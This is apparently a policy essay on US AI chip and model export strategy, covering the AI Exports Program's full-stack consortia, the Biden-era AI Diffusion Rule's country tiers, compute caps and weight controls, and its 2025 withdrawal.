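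An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, costs its developer almost nothing to supply to one more country. In 2025 Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, built models from DeepSeek and Alibaba into its phones. The America First Policy Institute concludes that over 40 percent of African smartphone users now default to Chinese AI. But many people ignore the assistant on their phone, and Transsion's phones run Google's Android, so their users can easily get American AI too. In July 2026 Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored at or near the frontier on some benchmarks. Sacks, who had by then given up his official title but co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, took it as a reason to stick with a "pro-export vision".

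So the pre-emption argument is most convincing for models, but selling more chips is a poor way to pre-empt Chinese models, because they run well on American chips. Muhaj and Kennedy recommend competing directly, with cheaper mid-range systems and secure open-weight models, because most customers don't need frontier models. That would win users but bring in little revenue, which works against the scale argument. Releasing open-weight models is also hard to reconcile with denial, because Chinese developers can download them as easily as anyone else.

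### Does diffusion theory support exports?

An older argument about how technology makes countries powerful underlies much of this case. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives the best-known version in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that the lasting gains come from general-purpose technologies and go to the country that spreads them most widely through its own economy, a process that takes decades. He rejects the view that a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits.

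Ding tests the two views on past industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy, and Ding gives much of the credit to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing. A century later Japan took over large parts of the market in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Japan never did, which Ding attributes to the United States using computers across more of its economy. In both cases, a large supply of ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to their own industries mattered more than a handful of brilliant inventors.

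In Ding's theory, America gains when its own hospitals, factories and government offices use AI well. If a Kenyan hospital uses American AI well, Kenya gets most of the productivity gain and the American supplier gets a fee. Muhaj and Kennedy extend the argument to exports when they write that AI is becoming a general-purpose input and that power therefore goes to the ecosystem with the widest adoption. Their first claim is close to Ding's, but the second needs a separate argument, such as one based on lock-in or scale.

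Measuring success by market share abroad is closer to the theory that Ding rejects. Japan had a large share of the world memory chip market in the 1980s, and by a test like Sacks's it was winning. Some of Ding's reasoning does apply to exports. Foreign developers who build on American tools may produce software that American companies then use, and an ally that grows richer with AI is a stronger ally. But these benefits are indirect, and the second depends on the country remaining an ally.

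The theory gives firmer support to the parts of the administration's program that promote AI adoption. The July 2025 AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), identifies the bottleneck as "limited and slow adoption" of AI, especially in large organisations, and singles out health care. But the theory also strengthens the case for limiting chip sales to China, because if power comes from spreading AI through an economy, a rival needs large numbers of chips to run models for its factories and offices.

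The two camps also disagree about timing. According to the Carnegie Endowment, people who favour control often expect sudden breakthroughs within a few years, while those who favour diffusion tend to expect AI to change economies gradually. Ding's cases all involve gradual change, so they are a poor guide to AI if a few years' lead proves decisive, as Amodei expects.

### The policy of July 2025

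The administration adopted the export case on 23 July 2025 in two documents. One of them, the AI Action Plan, directs the Commerce and State departments to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for friends and allies. The definition of the full stack quoted by MeriTalk includes standards as well as products. The plan's international chapter calls leaving foreign demand unmet an unforced error, because those countries would turn to America's rivals. The plan also calls for wider export controls on adversaries, as PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* reported, so it treats export promotion and denial as complementary.

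The second document, Executive Order 14320, turned the idea into a program. It commits the government to reducing other countries' dependence on adversaries' AI "by supporting the global deployment of United States-origin AI technologies", according to the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. Beyond sales, the aim is to get American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide, as quoted by CyberScoop. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program, and the department launched it on the deadline, 21 October 2025, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*.

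### What a full-stack package contains

The detailed rules came the following April, in a call for proposals published in the Federal Register (2026). Companies apply as a consortium, which can be of any size and legal form, and must offer something at each of five layers:

1. hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. data pipelines and labelling systems
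3. AI models and systems
4. security for those models and systems
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care, farming or government administration

A buyer need not take all five. Telecommunications are an optional extra, although *America's AI Export Strategy* had recommended that the government make them part of the stack. That paper came from New York University's DRI, which also published Muhaj and Kennedy.

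An "anchor member" leads each consortium and must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States and no foreign parent. Foreign companies may join as ordinary members, but companies from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, may not take part even as subcontractors. For the hardware, the department presumes that a package is American enough if at least 51 percent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. A package built around chips from Taiwan could have difficulty meeting that test, but the notice allows officials to waive it.

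The rules for models are stricter. The company that owns a model must be at least 51 percent American-owned. An open-weight model can also qualify if an American-controlled company deploys and supports it and its developer isn't from a country of concern. A French open-weight model could therefore qualify with American support, but a Chinese one could not. In exceptional cases a foreign company may, as a "National Champion Enterprise", supply the model or most of the hardware for a package sold in its own country. This is a concession to governments that want their own industry to share in the work.

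In return, a chosen consortium gets a place on a menu that American diplomats and trade officials show to foreign buyers. It may also get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of its export licences, and priority when officials refer projects to federal lenders. Under the notice, selection doesn't guarantee a licence, a loan or a customer, and every shipment remains subject to the export controls.

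Money may be the larger constraint. The order relies on existing agencies, chiefly the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation. The bank had about $100 billion left to lend in September 2025, and the corporation may invest up to $205 billion over six years. The America First Policy Institute notes that neither sum is reserved for AI, that the bank's chair has other plans for its money, and that the corporation has never committed more than $12 billion in a year. The institute wants a quarter of each limit set aside for AI, or about $75 billion in total. That is 11 percent of what five American companies plan to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

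### Thirty-three consortia

The program had drawn 78 applications by the deadline of 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). That was three times what officials had expected, and IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that they also worried about having too few staff to handle the work. The department had intended to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal, or around September, but it did not name the first 33 consortia until 16 November, under the program's new name, the American SI Exports Program.

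The 33 groups have 19 anchor companies, since several companies lead more than one group. Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake are on the list, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). Salesforce is too. Its package consists of its own cloud platform, data tools from Informatica, and AI agents that run on models from Salesforce and other companies, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Applications for a second phase were due to open on 30 November. In that phase, companies can apply with a single foreign deal in mind and need to supply only the layers it requires.

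The 33 packages on the program's menu are not themselves exports. Salesforce says it already supports government work in more than 30 countries, and it might well have won its next foreign contract without help. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) makes this its main criticism, arguing that the government should use the program as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Before the program took shape, CNAS (2025), a defence think tank, similarly advised the government to spend public money only where private companies wouldn't go alone, and to concentrate on "swing markets" that matter more to Washington than to investors.

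The call for proposals favours packages for markets where American help could sway a buyer's choice between American technology and technology from a country of concern. But it sets no cap on the number of packages and uses no fixed scoring, and officials will select any proposal they find to be in the national interest. A fair test of the program would be a list of contracts won that would otherwise probably have gone to a Chinese supplier. The number of consortia and total sales could both be high even if the program had changed nothing.

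### Are chips interchangeable?

Sceptics object that lock-in, on which this case mostly depends, hardly applies to chips. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and the owner of a data center can then buy from someone else. PyTorch also runs on AMD's and Google's chips. Anthropic uses processors from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, which shows that a skilled developer can work with several kinds at once. Changing models can be even easier, since a company that reaches one over the internet may only have to edit a few lines of code and test the results. AI that writes software should also lower the cost of rewriting it for a different chip. On this view, a country can buy American chips today and Huawei's in 2030, so the sale would give America no lasting influence.

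Advocates can accept much of this and still defend the policy. The Carnegie Endowment reports that some of them already doubt that American companies' advantage will last, and see that as a reason to sell quickly. They expect lock-in to come from cloud services and business software, higher up the stack, because customers store their data, train their staff and rebuild their procedures around one supplier. A ministry that runs its tax system on an American cloud won't move it to save 10 percent on chips. This is the best argument for exporting a full stack, and it means that chip sales alone are weak evidence of influence.

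It also makes the second phase of the program look odd. The Commerce Department has let companies sell only the layers a buyer asks for, which makes deals easier to close but lock-in less likely. CNAS had recommended a modular program, and the approach makes commercial sense because few buyers want to replace everything at once. But a government that combines American chips with a Chinese model and local applications keeps most of its freedom to leave the American stack.

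Buyers can foresee lock-in, and many don't want it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told an audience in India that American companies would build AI infrastructure that partner countries could truly control: "They build it; it's yours." Muhaj and Kennedy quote the line with approval. The pitch is misleading unless partners can replace the American parts whenever they like. The administration is telling customers abroad that they won't depend on American technology while telling voters at home that the world will, and the two claims can't both be fully true.

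### Partners and China

People cite market share to defend both selling to partners and selling to China, but it is possible to support one without the other. Sacks himself told Fox Business that "restricting China makes sense" and that he wanted to win the rest of the world. The America First Policy Institute wants more exports to partners but no high-end chips for China, and would also ban sales to China of the lithography machines that China has used to make its own AI chips. The Foundation for American Innovation says export controls gave the United States time to sell to everyone else.

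The mechanisms work differently for sales to partners and sales to China. Either kind of sale can keep a customer from Huawei, but only sales to China add to China's compute. Lock-in is also harder in China because the government is paying for a replacement, with a $47.5 billion chip fund in 2024 alone. Only the scale argument is the same, since a dollar of Chinese revenue pays for as much research as any other. The decisions to allow sales of the H20 and later the H200 to China therefore need a separate defence.

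Exporting chips to partners and denying compute to China are hard to separate in practice, because a Chinese company can end up using chips sold to a partner. The America First Policy Institute describes a $2.5 billion data center in Malaysia where ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has used 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H100. Sacks's measure would count these chips towards America's share of global compute, even though, by the logic of denial, they narrow its lead over China.

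The Commerce Department acted on both views on 16 November 2026, when it named the 33 consortia and announced the rule on remote access, which Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule restricts data centers that serve Chinese companies and requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned buyers that file reports from the licence requirement. Most shipments to Malaysia had needed no licence before. Faster licence review, previously a minor benefit, is now one of the better reasons for a consortium with a Malaysian customer to join.

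## The AI Diffusion Rule: sharing chips on conditions

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), published a month before the AI Diffusion Rule, divides the American debate about sharing AI into three strategies. It draws on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and officials in the United States, the Gulf and India. Two of the strategies, control and diffusion, roughly match compute denial and technology-stack export, except that the control camp wanted to keep advanced AI from nearly everyone outside a small group of allies, not only from China. The third strategy, leverage, is to use American chips as a bargaining tool.

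Supporters of conditional sharing disagree about what to ask for. According to the Carnegie Endowment survey, Lennart Heim, an analyst at RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, wanted conditions related to AI. Buyers might have to guard model weights against theft, keep a register of their chips, report AI incidents and check who was using new data centers. A broader version would also ask for votes at the United Nations, military bases or a break with Huawei. The narrow version is easier to defend, because a country that has already granted a military base in return for chips has less reason to let inspectors into its data centers as well.

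Either version depends on asking for the right amount in return. If Washington asks for too little, it gives away a strategic technology for minor concessions, and if it asks for too much, it loses the deal. Negotiating also takes time. The model for the approach was a deal between Microsoft and G42, the leading technology company in the United Arab Emirates. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) describes how G42 gave up its investments in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner in exchange for Nvidia chips. The Biden administration liked the result, but the negotiations had taken months and officials didn't think they could repeat them for every country and every deal.

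The AI Diffusion Rule turned this kind of deal into a standing offer with published terms. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS told its enforcement staff in May 2025 to ignore the rule. Arguments about how it would have worked therefore rest on its text and on forecasts.

### Three groups of countries

Under the earlier rules, a company could send an H100 to Poland or Brazil without a licence. On 13 January, BIS (2025) issued a rule requiring a licence to ship the most tightly controlled category of data-center chip to any destination. BIS gave most countries some way around the requirement, on more generous terms for some than for others.

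Eighteen allies got the best terms: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Their companies could buy unlimited chips under a licence exception. Each buyer signed a one-time promise not to pass the chips to anyone outside the group without permission, and the seller had to send that promise to BIS only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. The exception depended on the buyer's ownership as well as its location, so it didn't cover a Polish company's data center in Germany.

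China and the other arms-embargoed countries faced the same presumption of denial as before. Every other country, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia" in the words of Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), went into a middle group. Most of the rule's complexity concerns this group.

### How the middle group could buy chips

Each country in the middle group got an allocation of 790 million TPP, equivalent to about 49,900 H100 chips at 15,832 TPP each. The allocation covered 2025 through 2027, and chips that arrived before 2025 didn't count towards it. BIS would presume approval for licences until the country reached its limit, and refuse them after that. If a government gave Washington the assurances it wanted, BIS could raise the limit by up to 100 percent.

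Small orders were exempt from the allocation. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,699 H100s, without a licence. BIS treated a parent company and everything it owned as one buyer, so a company couldn't raise its limit by setting up subsidiaries.

Large orders could escape it too, if the buyer became a validated end user. BIS vets such a buyer in advance, and sellers can then ship to it without applying for a licence each time. The rule created two kinds for data centers. A universal validated end user had to come from the United States or one of the 18 allies, and a single authorisation let it build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. But it had to respect ceilings on where it put its advanced chips, measured by TPP:

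- no more than 25 percent outside the United States and the 18 allies
- no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group
- for American companies, no more than 50 percent outside the United States

A national validated end user could come from any country that wasn't under embargo, but needed a separate authorisation for each country where it wanted to operate. Its limit in each country rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5.06 billion TPP (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027.

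BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips belonging to validated end users of either kind did not count towards a country's allocation. This exemption matters more than the 50,000-chip figure that dominated the debate. An American cloud company with a million H100s could put 70,000 of them in Poland, which is more than Poland's whole allocation, and a second American company could do the same. The allocation therefore limited how many chips Polish companies could own without special status, but not the total computing power in Poland.

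In return, validated end users had to accept considerable supervision. By January 2026 their data centers had to meet the federal government's strictest security standard for unclassified cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either round-the-clock patrols or perimeter sensors with a 15-minute response time. Companies could not let anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or armed forces enter the data center unescorted, and they had to end their dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from embargoed countries. Twice a year they had to report how many chips they held and where.

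National applicants faced further demands, including handing over a list of current and potential customers. They also had to explain how they could verify that their chips were still in the country, for example by timing signals between the chips and secure servers nearby. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip is close to the server. The rule is less clear about what their governments had to do. In one passage, officials "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving an applicant, but another passage makes an arrangement between the two governments a condition.

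### A Polish company wants 20,000 chips

Suppose a data-center company in Warsaw wanted 20,000 H100s in early 2025. Under the October 2023 rules, it could simply have bought them. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, its order came to about 317 million TPP (20,000 × 15,832), and it had four main options.

| Route | Limit | In H100s | What it meant for this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,699 a year | Delivery would take 12 years |
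| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP for all of Poland through 2027 | 49,900 | The order would use 40 percent of Poland's allocation |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | The order would fit easily, once BIS approved the company |
| Renting from a universal validated end user | 7 percent of the provider's own computing power | Depends on the provider | The provider would need at least 286,000 H100s in total |

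Ordinary licences drew on Poland's allocation first come, first served. The allocation had room for two orders of this size, and BIS would have refused the third. There would have been room for four if the Polish government had secured the full increase. Applicants had to submit a purchase order, and their licences would generally last one year instead of the usual four, which made it hard to reserve part of the allocation for later.

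National status allowed far more chips, but the company would have had to meet the security requirements first, and it might not have been able to wait. Harithas (2025) points out in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that developers usually borrow to build data centers and rely on rapid customer deployment to repay the loans. An owner with empty racks and loan payments due would probably lease the building to an American cloud company that already had universal status. The Polish company would then be the American company's landlord, or perhaps its customer, instead of running the data center itself.

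Leasing also had limits. To install 20,000 H100s in Poland without exceeding the 7 percent limit, a provider needed about 286,000 in total, more than all the H100s and H200s in xAI's Colossus fleet in mid-2025. Only a few companies were that large. But the Polish company could rent chips in Germany or Virginia over the internet, which the rule allowed for nearly everything except training the very largest models. It could also buy weaker chips, which didn't count towards the allocation.

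### How a fixed cap buys fewer chips

Because the limits were set in TPP, fewer chips of each new generation fit within them. CSIS calculated how many newer Nvidia products the national allocation would cover, and its results imply ratings of about 36,000 TPP for the B200 and 60,000 for the GB300.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the 790 million allocation | TPP needed for 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
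| H100 | 15,832 | 49,900 | 317 million |
| B200 | 36,000 | 21,900 | 720 million |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 13,200 | 1.2 billion |

If the Warsaw company had changed its order to 20,000 GB300s, it would have needed one and a half times Poland's entire allocation. As a national validated end user, it could have bought them from the third quarter of 2025, when the company limit was 1.27 billion TPP. The limit rose to 1.58 billion in the last quarter.

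A capped country doesn't lose computing power by buying newer chips, since 13,200 GB300s do as much arithmetic on paper as 49,900 H100s. But it falls further behind everyone without a cap, so CSIS is only partly right to say that the cap becomes harsher over time. In mid-2025, the Colossus fleet alone held about four times as many chips with the H100's processor as a middle-group country could license in three years, and the largest American companies were growing quickly.

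The way BIS calculates TPP also made the cap tighter for buyers who wanted chips for training. A third of the GB300's rating comes from its speed at 4-bit arithmetic, which most AI training did not use. If BIS had rated the chip at 8 bits, the allocation would have covered about 19,750 GB300s.

Regular increases would have dealt with the first problem, and CSIS recommended reviewing the limits annually. BIS promised an annual review for the years after 2027 but gave no figures, saying that security needs and the industry were changing too fast. For 2025 to 2027, it scheduled increases in the limits for validated companies but not in the limits for countries.

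### Controlling the weights of the largest models

The rule also created a new entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No existing model had reached that threshold in January 2025. Developers needed a licence to send these weights to any country. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could use an exception if they stored the weights in a building that met the main security requirements. BIS would presume denial of licence applications from all other companies.

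The control also covered models developed entirely by non-Americans. If a company in India trained a model of this size on chips subject to US export controls, the foreign direct product rule brought the model's weights under American jurisdiction, and the company would have needed a licence from BIS to send them abroad. Fine-tuning or compressing the model didn't remove the control.

A country's allocation of H100s, running at full theoretical speed, could complete a training run at the threshold in about 12 days. BIS therefore also barred validated end users from training models above the threshold outside the favoured countries, or for customers based outside them, without permission. They could still fine-tune such models there, using up to 25 percent of the original training operations, and rent out chips for inference. A bank in São Paulo could therefore use a frontier American model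 in a Brazilian data center, but a Brazilian developer had no obvious place to train a competing model.

Open-weight models were exempt from 4E091, and they also set its threshold. The control did not cover any model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model. This makes sense, since restricting a model is pointless when anyone can download its equal. But BIS didn't limit whose open-weight models counted, so any Chinese developer could have loosened the American control by publishing a good enough model. DeepSeek released R1 with open weights a week after the rule came out.

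CSIS worried that the exemption would encourage countries in the middle group to build open models, a field in which Chinese developers were strong. But it saw that this might not happen at the frontier, because a company renting chips for a very large training run can't prove beforehand that it will publish the result, and a cautious provider might turn it away. CSIS thought middle-group developers would more likely turn to smaller, efficient open models, many of them built on Chinese ones.

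BIS has since used a blunter method. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on 12 June 2026 it directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way around their cyber safeguards. The AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict ordinary use of American models, and even its controls on model weights exempted regular foreign employees of companies based in the favoured countries.

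### Why officials wanted a formula

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in the rule's introduction that it expected more capable models to help non-experts make chemical and biological weapons, and to assist cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also expected the same models to improve health care, education and food supply when "validated entities operating under secure conditions" held them. If the danger depends on who has the technology and how well they protect it, vetting the holders makes sense. It is less obvious why a vetted holder should also face a cap on quantity.

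The Carnegie Endowment commentary published on the day of the rule's release gives a more practical explanation. Chinese institutions might be renting chips from overseas cloud services or using shell companies to build data centers in countries that could still import them. Officials wanted American cloud companies, and a few trusted local ones, to act as gatekeepers. They also wanted to stop negotiating licences one at a time and to keep the most important American data centers from moving to undemocratic countries with cheap energy and plenty of capital.

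Heim (2025), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, treats the rule as an attempt to do three things that seem to conflict: keep the United States and its partners ahead in AI, manage the security risks, and let useful technology spread. Heim sees compute as the "strategic leverage point" that might make this possible, and finds that the rule positions the favoured countries' cloud companies to lead. The leverage comes from scarcity, because a country that wants a large AI industry needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, and almost all of them fall under American jurisdiction.

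That leverage grows with a buyer's ambitions. A hospital group that needs 500 H100s has to concede almost nothing, because it can use the low-volume exception, while a company like G42 has to open its records, change its suppliers and accept inspections. The conditions were narrower than the ones Heim and O'Keefe had discussed. BIS required security measures, chip counts and customer lists, and forbade uses that enabled human rights abuses, but it did not require buyers to report AI incidents or their governments to set up safety institutes. Most of the conditions were meant to keep chips and model weights from leaking.

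Rhodium Group infers that the rule also aimed to make other countries dependent on American infrastructure and standards before China had enough chips to offer an alternative. Advocates of exporting the technology stack make a similar pre-emption argument, but they would sell as fast as possible, while BIS proposed to make buyers qualify first.

### Allies in the second rank

The list of 18 countries left out 19 of NATO's 32 members, including Poland and the three Baltic states, some of Washington's firmest supporters after Russia invaded Ukraine. It included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, and Rhodium Group noted that this split a single market in two. Oktay, in *The US AI Diffusion Framework*, objected that the rule would divide the world into AI "haves" and "have nots" according to countries' willingness to side with America against China. Poland's exclusion shows that willingness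 wasn't enough. CSIS suspects that officials also considered whether a country could police re-exports as strictly as the United States does.

Before the rule came out, an industry source warned Winter-Levy that country caps would become a "trustometer", a public measure of how much Washington trusted each government. BIS made these levels of trust easy to compare by giving Switzerland the same allocation as much poorer countries without a similar record of cooperation.

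Defenders replied that the limit would affect few of these countries, because most had no plans for a data center large enough to reach it and American cloud companies could still build there. CSIS's own figures support this, since only four countries in the middle group had more than a gigawatt of AI data centers planned. But the reply addresses only the economic complaint. The diplomatic complaint remains because, as CSIS also wrote, telling a country it was never going to win is very different from telling it "you are not allowed to try."

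The economic complaint was serious for countries with large data center plans. Malaysia's data centers were on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, which would have made it the third-largest host in the world. But ByteDance alone expected to lease 628 of those megawatts, so BIS intended part of Malaysia's loss. The rule's limits on India are harder to explain, because most of its roughly 3,000 planned megawatts had closer ties to American cloud companies. India's richest businessman, Mukesh Ambani, had also announced a giant campus in Gujarat that would have depended on Nvidia's newest chips.

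Although the rule offended Poland, it was a modest improvement, at least on paper, for some other countries in the middle group, such as the Emirates. Buyers in the Gulf and parts of Central Asia had needed a licence for every advanced chip since 2023. The rule let them place small orders without a licence and gave them a published route for large ones.

### Could BIS have run it?

The rule filled 41 pages of the Federal Register. BIS would have had to keep a running total of chip exports to well over a hundred countries, join three other departments in vetting data-center companies, check the companies' twice-yearly reports, and be ready to inspect sites around the world. CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) supported the rule's security aims but advised officials not to write requirements they lacked the capacity to enforce. It also warned that even a short pause in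 the controls could let buyers stockpile and smuggle chips.

Supporters could answer that the old system was laborious too. One authorisation for a company like Microsoft would replace a long series of licence applications, and BIS aimed to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days. CSIS, which was critical of much of the rule, thought the reduced licensing work could free staff for enforcement.

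This defence works well for American cloud companies but poorly for the Warsaw company. Large American providers already met many of the security requirements, and BIS set itself no comparable deadline for national applicants. If BIS had run short of staff, foreign applicants would have waited longest and lost more customers to American providers in the meantime, as they would have under a deliberate preference for American companies.

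### Would buyers have turned to China?

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, which Oracle called "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". They argued that restrictions on most of the world would hand the market to Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. They also had commercial reasons to oppose the rule. Chip caps would limit Nvidia's sales, and Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably take it past the 7 percent ceiling.

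Administration officials replied that China had no chips to spare. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data center outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies were still smuggling and stockpiling foreign ones. CSIS cites a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that China would make 1.8 million of Huawei's Ascend chips by the end of 2025, when American companies would have 14.3 million AI chips in the United States alone, most of them much faster. For the three years the allocations covered, the officials had the stronger argument.

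CSIS thought a "Third Way" was the more likely danger. Well-funded countries such as India and the Gulf states would publicly accept the rule and use their allocations, while starting work on cheaper specialised chips that didn't depend on Washington or Beijing. These chips wouldn't match Nvidia's best, but they would be good enough for many industrial uses. CSIS compares this with China, which began spending heavily on self-sufficiency after the United States sanctioned Huawei in 2019. The comparison is a stretch, because Washington was cutting Huawei off but was still offering these countries tens of thousands of chips. Designing a competitive chip also takes years, as China has found with far more money and engineers than most of these countries have, but the rule would have given them a new reason to try.

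The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party also urged the administration to go ahead with the rule. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised the approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. A company's position on the rule was fairly easy to predict from what it sold. As with the China controls, Anthropic stood to gain, since restricting who could train frontier models abroad would have limited its future competitors.

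### What the rule denied and what it spread

The parts of the rule aimed directly at China added less than its length suggests, because BIS already presumed denial of export licenses for Chinese buyers. The rule added barriers in third countries: chip counts, customer lists, staff vetting and the ban on training the largest models for outsiders. These would have made smuggling and hidden ownership more difficult. But the rule expressly allowed validated end users to rent out chips for inference, so it did little to limit how widely a Chinese company could deploy a model it already had.

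The national allocations were also a form of denial, but they applied to countries the United States was not trying to defeat. They affected China indirectly, since fewer chips in Malaysia meant fewer that could be diverted to China. CSIS describes the rule as a way to reduce the pressure in a system that officials couldn't police at every point. The allocations also kept any new country from building a frontier AI industry without American approval. That fits the control strategy Winter-Levy described, which is based on the view that a race with three or four competitors is more dangerous than a race with two.

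The low-volume exception and universal status served to spread American technology. With 1,699 H100s, a buyer could run about 130 copies of a trillion-weight model, plenty for a ministry or a large company, and it could add as many again the following year. American cloud companies could keep building data centers in most of the world. The 25 and 7 percent ceilings would have constrained few of them at first, because more than three quarters of the world's AI data-center capacity was already in the United States and the 18 allied countries. National status served both purposes, since it offered foreign companies the most chips if they removed Chinese equipment and let American officials see their records.

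The requirement that American companies keep half their computing power in the United States served neither purpose very well. Moving a data center from Texas to Germany gives China nothing, and it brings American technology closer to German customers. The requirement makes sense only if officials wanted physical control of the machines in case AI became as important as they feared.

Together, these provisions would have let most countries use American AI while making it hard for them to build frontier AI independently. BIS could have pursued that aim with a narrower rule. In April 2025 CNAS advised the Trump administration to keep something like the caps for countries that might overtake the United States, naming the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and to make small quantities of chips easy to export. Such a rule would have spared Poland and the Baltic states, but it would also have singled out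 two wealthy Gulf monarchies that the new administration was eager to do business with. Winter-Levy has since put more weight on the inner circle of allies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

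## How the rule was withdrawn and what replaced it

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the head of BIS, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler, told his staff not to enforce it. The law firm Reed Smith (2025) noted that BIS still had to make the decision official with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of regulations. BIS published the notice eighteen months later.

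BIS argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with other countries, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Nvidia, Oracle and the allies left off the list of 18 had made the same complaints, which concern the rule's method more than its aim. BIS did not dispute that chips were reaching China through other countries. It promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" and a replacement rule. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg quoted BIS as saying the replacement would come "in the future".

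### Three notes in place of a rule

With the announcement BIS issued three guidance notes, which interpreted regulations that already existed.

BIS warned that anyone using advanced Chinese AI chips, including certain models of Huawei's Ascend, risked breaking American export law, with penalties that include prison. The warning depends on the foreign direct product rule. If a factory used American tools to make an Ascend chip without the licence it needed, a company that knowingly uses the chip is handling illegal goods, even if the company is Malaysian and the chip never leaves Malaysia. The warning appears to target China's chip industry, but it also helps American exporters by making the main rival product legally risky to buy.

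In another note, BIS warned that a seller might need a license if it knew its chips would train AI models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, even if the chips were in someone else's data center. The warning relied on "catch-all" controls, which apply to goods because of how the buyer intends to use them. Companies that rent out servers rarely know whether their customers are doing such training, so the warning did not affect most commercial renting.

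The remaining note listed warning signs that a buyer might be passing chips on to China, and suggested checks for sellers to make.

### Eighteen months on the books

A press release can't repeal a regulation, so the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, where Miller & Chevalier (2026) still found it in mid-2026. Companies had only BIS's assurance that the rule would not be enforced. Pillsbury, another law firm, says they were left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. A cautious exporter had to consider that a later administration might enforce the rule.

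On 19 November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who wants tighter controls on China, asked the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to decide whether the May press release was itself a "rule". The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and Congress can then vote to overturn them. If telling officials to ignore a regulation amounts to repealing it, the press release should have gone to Congress first. GAO can only decide whether the Act applies. It can't order an agency to enforce anything, and BIS went on ignoring the AI Diffusion Rule until the formal repeal.

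The promised replacement was slow to arrive. The Commerce Department sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March.

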